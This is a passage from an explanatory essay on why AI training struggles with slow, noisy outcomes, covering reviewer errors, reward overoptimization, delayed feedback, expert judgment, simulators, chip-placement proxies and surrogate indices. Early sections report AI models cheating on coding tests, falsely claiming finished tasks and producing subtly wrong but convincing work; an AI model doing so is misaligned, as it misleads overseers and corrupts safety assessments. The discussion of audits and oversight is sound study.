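Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers may find an agent's errors harder to spot than a human colleague's. Agents may make mistakes that no one would think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They can also produce more work than people have time to check, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. Different agents' mistakes may also be correlated, which would make their results harder to combine.

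Science often recovers from bad judgments because later experiments expose them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

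The argument is theoretical, and its central step can hold even if errors become less common. Suppose that agents write 1,000 reports, of which 750 are sound, 200 contain obvious errors and 50 contain subtle ones. Reviewers accept all the sound reports, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with subtle errors. The share of reports with errors falls from 25% before review to 8% after it, but subtle errors rise from 20% to 69% of all errors. A second review by similar people would find few of the errors that remain.

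Training can make errors more common if reviewers approve flawed work more often than sound work. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of reports with subtle errors but only 80% of sound ones, perhaps because sound reports admit more uncertainty. If each round of training makes a type of report more common in proportion to its approval rate, ten rounds will increase the number of reports with subtle errors from one for every 15 sound reports to more than one for every five.

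Which of these cases is more realistic depends on the task. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong outputs more convincing, but their tasks had clear answers, and their evaluators were not experts with unlimited time. Bowkis and colleagues cite recent models that cheated on coding tests or falsely claimed to have finished a task, but acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

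### Limits, fresh ratings and audits

Developers can stop optimizing before the true value starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the divergence penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. To choose when to stop, a developer must know roughly where the true value peaks, and they can't tell this from the predicted ratings, which keep rising after the peak.

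Stopping early also gives up some of the benefit of optimization, as the stronger penalty did in the example with four transit proposals. Capping rewards prevents extreme errors from dominating, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can also remove real information. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to increase gains or limit losses beyond the caps.

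Another option is to collect fresh ratings during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a training run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would increase the final gold score by:

β · d · log k

With β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 points to a peak gain of about 1.8. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail if the rounds become too short.

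Fresh ratings correct the reward model where it differs from the raters' judgment. If it has learned to reward absurdly long answers, raters will see those answers and mark them down. But if the raters themselves overrate beautiful drawings, new ratings will include the same 5-point bonus. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were in effect giving fresh ratings of the optimized outputs, and on the reading task they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

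Developers can detect errors that raters share by testing the raters on cases with known answers. They can include outputs known to be wrong among those under review and measure how often raters accept them, before and after the model is trained. With 100 wrong programs from each version of the model, this audit would have about a 75% chance of detecting an increase like the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Developers who can measure true value at several stages of training can also estimate when overoptimization starts to reduce it, and stop there.

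For fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest audits that use problems experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or completed research whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. They also propose having one team hide errors in research papers while another tries to find them. These audits are informative about new work only if reviewers make similar mistakes on it. An audit also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, because the audit score then becomes another proxy to optimize.

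A developer can produce new audit cases for programs whenever they are needed. Audit cases for transit plans are harder to get, because completed projects are scarce and a language model may already have read about the results of many of them.

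## Why slow and costly outcomes teach so little

Auditing a group of raters requires some completed transit projects, and training a system on project results instead of advance ratings would require many more. Learning from results is hard partly because long-term feedback is slow, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Projects are also expensive, their results depend on much besides the design, nobody sees how the rejected designs would have done, and cities change while planners wait.

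### Comparing two designs

If 20 comparable transit projects start each year and each takes ten years to produce results, cities will have committed to 200 projects before they see the first result.

Suppose also that half the projects run long trains every ten minutes and the other half run short trains every five. An analyst who wants to know which works better needs this many projects of each kind:

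n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the two averages, in standard deviations of the results. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True difference (δ) | Projects of each kind | Wait for the last result, at 20 projects a year | Wait at 2.5 projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 49 years | 324 years |
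| 0.5 | 63 | 16 years | 60 years |
| 1.0 | 16 | 12 years | 23 years |

In the top row, cities need about 39 years to start all 784 projects, and the last one takes another ten years to produce results. The right-hand column uses roughly the rate at which the projects in the American reviews opened.

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations can matter to a city. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. For rail, leaving out two outliers, the gap between actual and forecast traffic had a standard deviation of 28% of the forecast. On a line forecast to carry 40,000 passengers a day, 0.2 standard deviations is about 2,200 passengers a day.

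The 5% limit is stricter than a planner needs, because a city has to build something even without conclusive evidence. If the true difference is 0.2, the better design will have the better average after 50 projects of each kind about 84% of the time. Starting those 100 projects would take five years, so the planner could have a useful hint after 15 years instead of 49.

Noise affects these figures more than delay does. Ridership also depends on fuel prices, local employment and how well the operator runs the line. If these factors doubled the standard deviation, detecting the same difference in ridership would take four times as many projects.

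Cost limits how many projects a system can learn from. The projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample, most of them roads, cost about $280 million each in 2004 prices. At that price, 784 would cost about $220 billion. No developer would spend that much to train a model, so the system would have to learn from whatever cities chose to build.

### Unbuilt designs and a changing world

A city that builds one train line gets no direct evidence about the design it rejected. Results from another city help only if the two cities are similar. If dense cities tend to choose frequent short trains, analysts may credit the trains with passengers who came because of the density. Assigning designs to cities at random would remove this problem, but cities usually have reasons to prefer one.

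Missing comparisons can also keep a mistaken judgment from being corrected. If no city builds proposal D because raters distrust unfamiliar layouts, there will never be ridership figures to show that the raters were wrong. Recruiters and admissions officers have a similar problem. They typically don't see how their choices turn out, according to the teaching notes *Expertise*, and they are even less likely to follow the people they turned away.

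Old results can mislead even when they are accurate. In Denmark, road traffic fell for the first time in decades after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, when fuel prices rose and real wages dropped. Forecasters took this for a lasting trend and adjusted their models to fit it. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and the average error of their forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about ten years, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues report.

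More data cannot fully correct for this. Suppose that short trains are now ahead by 0.2 standard deviations, and that their advantage typically drifts at random by 0.05 a year. Over ten years, the typical drift is 0.05 · √10, or about 0.16. Even if we measured today's advantage exactly, we would have about a 10% chance of picking the design that is worse in ten years, and about a 23% chance of picking the one that is worse in 30.

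### When delay adds a cost and when it multiplies the loss

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analyzed how delay affects a learner that makes a long series of decisions and improves as results come in. They measured the learner's regret, meaning the total reward it loses compared with always making the single choice that proves best in hindsight. The effect of delay on regret depends on whether the world is stable.

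In a stable world, where each choice's results always follow the same distribution, delay adds a roughly fixed amount:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + constant · G

G is the largest number of decisions waiting for results at any one time, which is 200 in the transit example. The learner may make 200 poor choices before it gets any evidence, but after that, results arrive as fast as it makes new decisions. It always works from evidence that is 200 decisions old, which does little harm if old evidence is still valid.

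An advertising system that shows 1,000 ads a second and gets each result ten seconds later is waiting for 10,000 results at any moment. It shows 86 million ads a day, so the delay hardly matters. Transit planners are waiting for only 200 results, but they may make just 2,000 decisions in a century, so the delay matters much more.

The loss can be much greater if the world changes. In what researchers call an adversarial problem, a guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of rewards, including one that changes at the worst moments. Joulani and colleagues' method handles this by running G + 1 copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. Each copy waits for the result of its last decision before it makes another, so it never experiences a delay, but it learns from only a small share of the results. If f(n) is the guaranteed limit on regret after n decisions without delay, the limit with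 delay becomes:

(G + 1) · f(n / (G + 1))

For many learners, f(n) grows as the square root of n, so delay multiplies the limit by √(G + 1), or about 14 when G is 200. A case where the best design changes after every 201 decisions shows why. The learner makes all 201 decisions before the first result arrives, with no evidence about the current situation, so they amount to one decision with 201 times as much at stake.

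The next table gives the limits on average regret per decision, as a share of the most a decision could earn. It sets the unknown constants to 1, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| | 2,000 decisions | 20,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 200 results outstanding, stable world | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 results outstanding, worst-case changes | 31.7% | 10.0% |

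The stable row contradicts the strictest version of the second claim, that a system cannot learn at all from distant results. The average loss in that row keeps shrinking, and delay matters less as decisions accumulate. But making 20,000 decisions at 20 a year would take a thousand years, and no city stays the same for that long.

These figures are upper limits, so actual losses may be smaller. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether the multiplied limit could be lowered for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices. Cities also don't change in the most damaging way possible, so transit planning probably falls between the second and third rows.

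Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, extended the theory to decisions with several steps. If K is the number of attempts and D is the sum of all their delays, their limit grows as √(K + D) when the learner also sees the losses other choices would have brought. For 2,000 attempts, each delayed by 200, this gives the same 31.7% as the table. When losses can change arbitrarily and the learner sees only those from its own choices, the limit grows faster, as (K + D)^(2/3), so the guarantee is weaker.

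### One result for many choices

A transit plan combines hundreds of choices about stations, fares, connections and timetables, but the learner may receive only a single number for the plan's success or failure. Working out which choices deserve the credit is a problem researchers call "credit assignment". The simplest reinforcement learning methods give every step of a successful attempt the same credit. Useless steps lose this credit over many attempts, because they appear in failures about as often as in successes.

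The number of projects needed rises with the number of choices. Suppose a plan contains 50 independent choices, each with a good and a bad option, and that together they account equally for all the variation in results. Each choice then explains 2% of the variation, and detecting its effect takes about 392 projects, half with each option. The same projects can test all 50 choices at once. With 500 choices, detecting each effect takes about 3,900 projects.

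Another way to see the difficulty is to measure the information in each result. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average:

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

If an attempt is scored only as a success or failure, the result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. A system that almost always fails therefore gets very little information from each attempt.

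The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that when a model learns to predict text, each token (a word or part of a word) provides up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens and receive at most 1 bit in return. He guesses that it writes more than a million tokens for longer tasks, such as software projects that take a person over an hour. He also cites Steve Newman's point that a model training on month-long projects would learn very slowly, since it would get only one bit from each.

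Ord's figures are limits on how much a model could learn, and he gives several reasons to interpret them cautiously. Partial credit can provide more than 1 bit per attempt. A bit about whether the model succeeded at a task may also be more valuable than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty online comment, because success is nearly always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says the continued success of reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with Ord's reasoning, which its author had at first accepted.

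One possible explanation is that a trained language model already has many relevant skills, so the reward only needs to select among them. Picking one of 1,000 strategies takes about 10 bits of information, far less than learning the strategy from scratch. If this is right, a model that already knew a lot about cities might need few transit results.

Noise would still be an obstacle. If one of two designs is better by 0.2 standard deviations, the outcome of a single project provides only about 0.007 bits of information about which one it is. At that rate, 10 bits would take about 1,400 projects. More detailed measurements would help, since ridership by station and hour reveals more about a plan than total ridership does.

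Estimates of what reinforcement learning costs are also uncertain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's models to estimate that the computing power used for this training must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in the computing power a model uses to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on how this training scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

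### Why mathematics and code are different

A programming problem with automatic tests avoids nearly all of these difficulties. If each test takes ten seconds, 100 machines can run the 784 trials from the transit example in about 80 seconds. The developer can start every attempt from the same point, which provides the comparisons that cities lack. The same program usually gets the same result each time, and a correct proof will still be correct in ten years. Even if each attempt provides less than 1 bit, the system can make millions of attempts.

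Progress in these fields has been fast. Ord's 2025 essay reports that OpenAI's o3 model succeeded half the time on engineering tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, and that the length of task models could handle was doubling every seven months. These figures come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although it later lowered some recent measurements by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tests can reliably measure.

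These figures do not isolate the effect of fast feedback, because the models also improved in other ways. Ord points out that AI companies chose mathematics and programming for extra training. He suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks it covers but little improvement elsewhere. This happened with DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. If he is right, better programming skills will not automatically make a model better at planning transit. Ord did not test this hypothesis, which was about future systems.

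Software also has slow outcomes. A test can show within seconds that a program works, but a company may need years to find out whether its engineers can maintain the code.

### How experts learn, and when they don't

Ratings made in advance could make up for scarce results if the raters had already learned from long experience. Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgment and Klein for studying skilled professionals, and they expected to disagree about when such experience produces reliable intuition. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and people must have the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's later handbook review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, gives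 much the same requirements.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, using cues some of which were missing from the medical literature, and they soon found out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, admissions officers and intelligence analysts.

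A person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly. The timing of feedback could explain why the sponsors in GAO's report predicted costs better than ridership, since they learn costs during construction and ridership only afterwards. But early feedback does not guarantee accurate forecasts. In earlier research, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that almost nine in ten transport projects overran their budgets.

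Feedback can also reinforce a mistake. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A transit agency could similarly mislead itself by running more trains on the line it expected to succeed.

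Experts often can't tell when they lack skill. As an army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he stayed confident in each new case. In fields with poor feedback, a developer might therefore gain little by keeping only the ratings that raters were most confident about.

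A model can be more consistent than the experts it learns from. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and a researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time. A reward model could improve on human raters in the same way, but it would keep any error the raters make consistently.

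### Forecasting ridership

Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual ridership for 27 rail projects completed between 1969 and 1998. For 25 of them, ridership was on average 51% below the forecast. The other two, both in Germany, had far more passengers than expected, and including them reduces the average shortfall to about 40%. The researchers counted passengers in the first year, which may exaggerate the shortfall if ridership was still growing.

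Rail forecasts did not improve over those 30 years. In the American reviews, however, average ridership rose from 42% of the forecast for the earliest projects to 75% for the latest. Forecasters may have learned something, but it took decades.

Deliberate slanting is another explanation for the errors, besides poor feedback. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected the reasons that project managers and researchers gave for inaccurate rail forecasts, and slanting was the second most common. Road projects usually face less competition for funds, so their promoters have less reason to inflate forecasts. Road traffic averaged about 10% above the forecast, and large overestimates were about as common as large underestimates.

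Raters who work for an AI developer don't have the rail forecasters' incentive to mislead, so the road forecasts may be a better guide to the raters' accuracy. Road forecasters, who also lacked a strong incentive to mislead, avoided most of the one-sided error, but their forecasts were still wrong by more than 20% for half of the projects.

People sometimes ignore results they already know. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members, including an expert in curriculum development, estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the expert about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

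### Forecasts over 25 years

Kahneman and Klein considered it "simply impossible" to forecast political events far ahead. They relied on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which experts did little better than well-informed outsiders. Tetlock has since objected that readers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Most forecasts in that study covered five years or less, so the study could not show that longer forecasts were futile.

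*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) evaluated longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers measured error by squaring the difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

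| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists had a clear advantage in forecasts about nuclear weapons but none in forecasts about borders. Both groups still predicted border changes more accurately than a rule that used the true overall frequency of changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Forecasts on both topics became less accurate further into the future, but error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

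The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they made their estimates quickly. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues found that this advantage would have been larger if Iran had also acquired a bomb, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Still, the results are evidence that experts can sometimes forecast decades ahead.

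Nobody could tell until 2022 which topic the specialists understood better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that any new experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to produce results. Researchers therefore learn how good long-range judgment is as slowly as planners learn about transit.

### What a rating in advance is worth

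In fields like transit planning, rating plans in advance does not solve the shortage of results, because raters have had to learn from the same few completed projects. A rater may still be able to tell, before any passengers arrive, that a tunnel is too steep for the trains or that a timetable allows too little time to change lines. Developers could ask about such problems separately and give less weight to raters' predictions of ridership, instead of collecting one overall score. Simulators and early indicators might supply some of the information raters lack.

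Weak ratings also have some value. In the earlier example, a perfect judge picking the best of ten drafts gained about 15 points. A judge whose ratings correlated only 0.2 with quality would still gain about 3. With transit plans, it is hard to know whether the correlation is 0.2, zero or negative.

Testing whether ratings predict results takes fewer projects than comparing two similar designs. With the same 5% limit and 80% chance of detection as before, a correlation of 0.5 between ratings and results takes about 29 completed projects to detect, and a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194. The 81 projects in the American reviews would be nearly enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, if developers could find raters who did not already know how the projects had turned out. But the test can cover only plans that were approved and built, so it would not measure how well the raters judge a plan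 like proposal D.

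## Substitutes for distant outcomes: simulators, early indicators and forecasts

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from measurements of the world instead of ratings made in advance. But a city that followed this advice would have to wait ten years to measure what a transit plan achieved, so it would need a substitute it could get sooner. It could test the plan in a simulator, compute a score from the plan itself, look for early signs after the line opens, or rely on a forecast.

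### Choosing what to measure

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user states a goal and a neural network selects the measurements that make up the reward. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked for the goal "improve my fitness", or use exam results for help with learning Spanish. Users also report how satisfied they are, which helps correct the network. Silver and Sutton expect this to let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of learning.

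The proposal requires people to judge measures in advance instead of individual plans. Measurements will show whether a particular exercise plan lowers the user's heart rate, but somebody still has to predict that a lower heart rate and more steps will mean better health decades later. The user's satisfaction can't confirm that prediction, because it too comes decades before the outcome. However, one judgment about a measure covers every plan the system tries, and researchers can check it against the medical records of people who are already old.

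No such judgment is needed when the quick measurement is itself the goal. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. A valid proof is what the user wanted, but anything a city can measure about a transit plan within a year is only a proxy for its goal.

### An economy with four workers

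A simulator can simulate decades in minutes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used one to design income taxes. The simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some are better builders than others. A separate system, the planner, sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulator divides the revenue equally among the workers.

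The planner and the workers both learn by reinforcement learning. Each worker tries to earn as much as possible after tax while working as little as possible. In one version, the planner tries to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality, which is 1 when all workers own the same amount and 0 when one worker owns everything. Because the workers keep adjusting to the taxes while the planner learns, it learns how a tax works after they have responded to it.

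The researchers compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where Saez's formula is optimal, the planner found nearly the same rates. In the full simulation, the planner scored more than 12% higher than the formula on the product of income and equality with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten. The four-worker training used a billion samples, or ten million simulated tax years if each sample is one time step.

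The simulator also exposed a loophole that nobody had programmed. High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax. A government would rather find such a loophole in a simulation than after passing the law.

Economists want simulated workers who adapt partly because of the Lucas critique, the argument that historical data are a poor guide to a new policy because people change their behavior in response to it. Zheng and colleagues write that their method avoids this problem, but it does so only to the extent that real people would adapt as the simulated workers do. The simulated workers are perfectly rational and have very few options. They can't change employers, hire an accountant or move abroad.

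An earlier paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested one AI-designed tax schedule on people. Groups of four American participants played a five-minute version of the simulation for money. The researchers removed trading because they could not build a usable interface for it, and cut the income thresholds to a third because people earned less than the simulated workers had. The AI-designed schedule did about as well as Saez's formula when measured by income times equality. It did significantly better than every alternative on a measure that gave more weight to poorer participants.

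This was a fair result for a schedule that had never been adjusted to people. But the researchers tested a simplified schedule that had been only competitive with Saez's in simulation too, so the result does not show whether the planner's larger gains would hold outside the simulator. Unlike the simulated workers, some participants blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the researchers think was partly due to the lack of trading.

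Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in practice.

A transit simulator would be reliable about some parts of a plan and not others. The physics of trains is well understood, so the simulator can determine whether trains could keep to a timetable. To predict how many people will stop driving, it needs a model of human behavior estimated from the same few completed projects. If its simulated passengers mind changing trains less than real ones do, an AI system trained on the simulator will learn to propose lines that make passengers change too often. Training on more simulated years would only make the system better at exploiting this error.

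### Scoring a chip layout in milliseconds

Chip designers wait hours rather than years for results, but even hours are too long for reinforcement learning. A block of a modern chip contains large components, called macros, and up to millions of small logic gates. Designers must place the macros so that the finished chip is fast and compact and uses little power. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to place macros one at a time.

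To evaluate a chip layout, commercial design software has to position the gates, route the wires and calculate the chip's properties. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that this takes many hours, and sometimes more than a day, per design. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations would take one copy of the software about 114 years.

AlphaChip therefore learned from a proxy that a program can compute in milliseconds. One part of it estimates wire length. For each group of connected components, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height:

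(max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

If the components lie between columns 2 and 5 and rows 3 and 7 of the grid, the estimate is 4 + 5 = 9. Shorter wires generally mean lower power consumption and faster signals. A second part estimates congestion, or how crowded the wires will be, from the most crowded 10% of grid cells. The third part is density, which measures how tightly the components are packed. The 2020 system treated density as a limit that no layout could exceed, while later versions include it in the score:

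proxy cost = wire length + ½ · density + ½ · congestion

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used these weights in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a critical study that they have since revised. The reward is the negative of the cost, because a lower cost is better.

Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts that AlphaChip's method had produced for one processor and ran the full design software on each. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the proxy's ranking of the layouts matched their ranking on each final property. If there are no ties, the correlation can be converted into the chance that, of two layouts picked at random, the one with the better proxy score is also better on the final property.

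| Final property | Rank correlation with the proxy | Chance that the proxy picks the better of two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total signal delay beyond the limit | 0.09 | 55% |
| Area | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst single delay beyond the limit | 0.05 | 53% |

With only 30 layouts, unrelated rankings would typically produce correlations between about -0.13 and 0.13, so the last three rows are consistent with no relationship. Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimizing this proxy is unsound.

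Google's team had already answered an earlier version of the study, which used an older chip technology and found correlations between −0.01 and 0.26. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call these correlations "weak but positive" for everything except area, which their system treats as a fixed limit. They point out that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly related to the goal, and that chatbots learn a great deal from predicting the next word. They also object that the study excluded every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9, and therefore most of its own results.

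That objection has some force. Correlations usually shrink when a sample includes only similar cases. For example, height predicts basketball skill less well among professionals than in the whole population. The revised study uses a newer technology, but it also leaves out high-cost layouts. However, a well-trained system produces mostly low-cost layouts and has to choose among them. The proxy may be good for ruling out terrible layouts but poor for finding the best one, which would fit what both sides report.

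One of Cheng and colleagues' nine main test cases shows how badly the proxy can mislead when it compares layouts from different sources:

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Actual wire length | Total delay beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.97 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial software | 1.02 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
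| Human experts | 1.26 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that reduce the proxy cost. Here it had the best proxy cost but the largest delays, while human experts had the worst proxy cost and the smallest delays. The mismatch was less extreme in the other cases, but on the two larger designs, human experts generally produced better final results than AlphaChip.

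Goldie and colleagues report contrary evidence from a blind trial on 20 blocks of Google's own AI chips, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts by their final properties. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. Google then used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of these chips. Outsiders can't check the trial, because the designs are secret and the software licenses forbid publishing such comparisons. Google's success also wouldn't prove that the proxy is accurate, since engineers can run the full software on a layout before they adopt it.

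The weak match extends beyond AlphaChip. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) ran six AI placement methods through the whole design process and found that the usual quick measures correlate weakly with the final design's properties. According to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), how a layout's many features combine to determine those properties is still an open problem. That paper favors learning the reward from experts' layouts, which makes human judgment the training signal again.

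Chip designers can find out within a day or so whether a proxy has misled them. They can have a system search 100,000 layouts using the quick score, then run the slow software on the best 20. A city can't check a transit plan this way, because the only full test is to build it.

### Predicting late results from early ones

Once a line has opened, early results can partly replace late ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a method for estimating a policy's long-term effect from its short-term effects. Analysts first use older data, in which both early indicators and long-term outcomes are known, to learn a prediction:

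index = expected long-term outcome, given the early indicators

They then calculate the index for people in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index of those who received the policy minus the average index of those who did not. Athey and colleagues applied this to a job-training program in California and found that employment during the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

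The method assumes that the policy affects the long-term outcome only through the early indicators. If two people have the same early employment record, whether one of them had the training must make no difference to their later prospects. The link between early and late results must also be the same in the old data and the new.

Suppose that on past transit lines, every 1,000 extra daily passengers in the first year were associated with 1,500 extra in the tenth. A city then offers free travel for a year, which attracts 4,000 extra passengers a day. An index based on the past lines predicts 6,000 extra daily passengers in year ten, but most of the newcomers may leave when fares return. The first-year gain is real, but it came from free travel, which the past lines did not offer.

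A failure of this kind has killed heart patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, found that patients who took either of two of these drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

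Athey and colleagues designed the index to evaluate policies already chosen. It is riskier as a reward, because a system searching for plans with a high index would be rewarded for finding tricks like the free year. The index would still shorten the wait. In the earlier example, indicators that arrive after two years instead of ten would cut the number of outstanding results from 200 to 40. But developers would first have to learn the index from completed projects, and the American reviews contain only 81.

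### A rule for comparing proxies

A city may have to choose between a cheap, inaccurate proxy that can score thousands of plans and an expensive, accurate one that can score only a few. A simple rule helps to compare them. Measure both the proxy and the true value in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then:

true value = ρ · proxy score + an error unrelated to the score

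The error averages zero even for the winner, so the expected gain from choosing the plan with the highest score is:

expected gain = ρ · expected top score

The expected top score is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 plans and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Plans scored | Expected top score | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 3.40 |

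The plan that the accurate proxy ranks best out of 10 is therefore better on average than the plan that the inaccurate proxy ranks best out of 1,000 (1.08 against 0.97). The inaccurate proxy would need more than 3,000 plans to match that, because the top score rises very slowly with the number of plans, while the gain is proportional to the correlation.

Scannell and Bosley (2016) used similar reasoning in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop even as laboratories became vastly faster at making and screening chemical compounds. They argue that speed matters less than how well results from a laboratory test or an animal model correlate with the effect on patients. In their calculations, a change of 0.1 in that correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds screened.

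The simple rule gives a similar answer. For a search through 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as searching about 75 times as many. Drug companies could easily count the compounds they screened, but they couldn't easily measure a correlation with patient results that were years away. A developer choosing a reward for transit plans would have the same difficulty.

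The rule also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as elsewhere. The chip layouts suggest that it may be weaker there, and overoptimization can make the best-scoring plans worse than ordinary ones. The table is therefore more reliable for 10 plans than for a million.

### Training on questions that time has answered

A forecast can take the place of a result that has not arrived yet, and developers can train a model to forecast without waiting. They take a model whose training text ends at a certain date and ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known. The model gives a probability p, and its penalty is the same squared error that Tetlock and colleagues used. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is:

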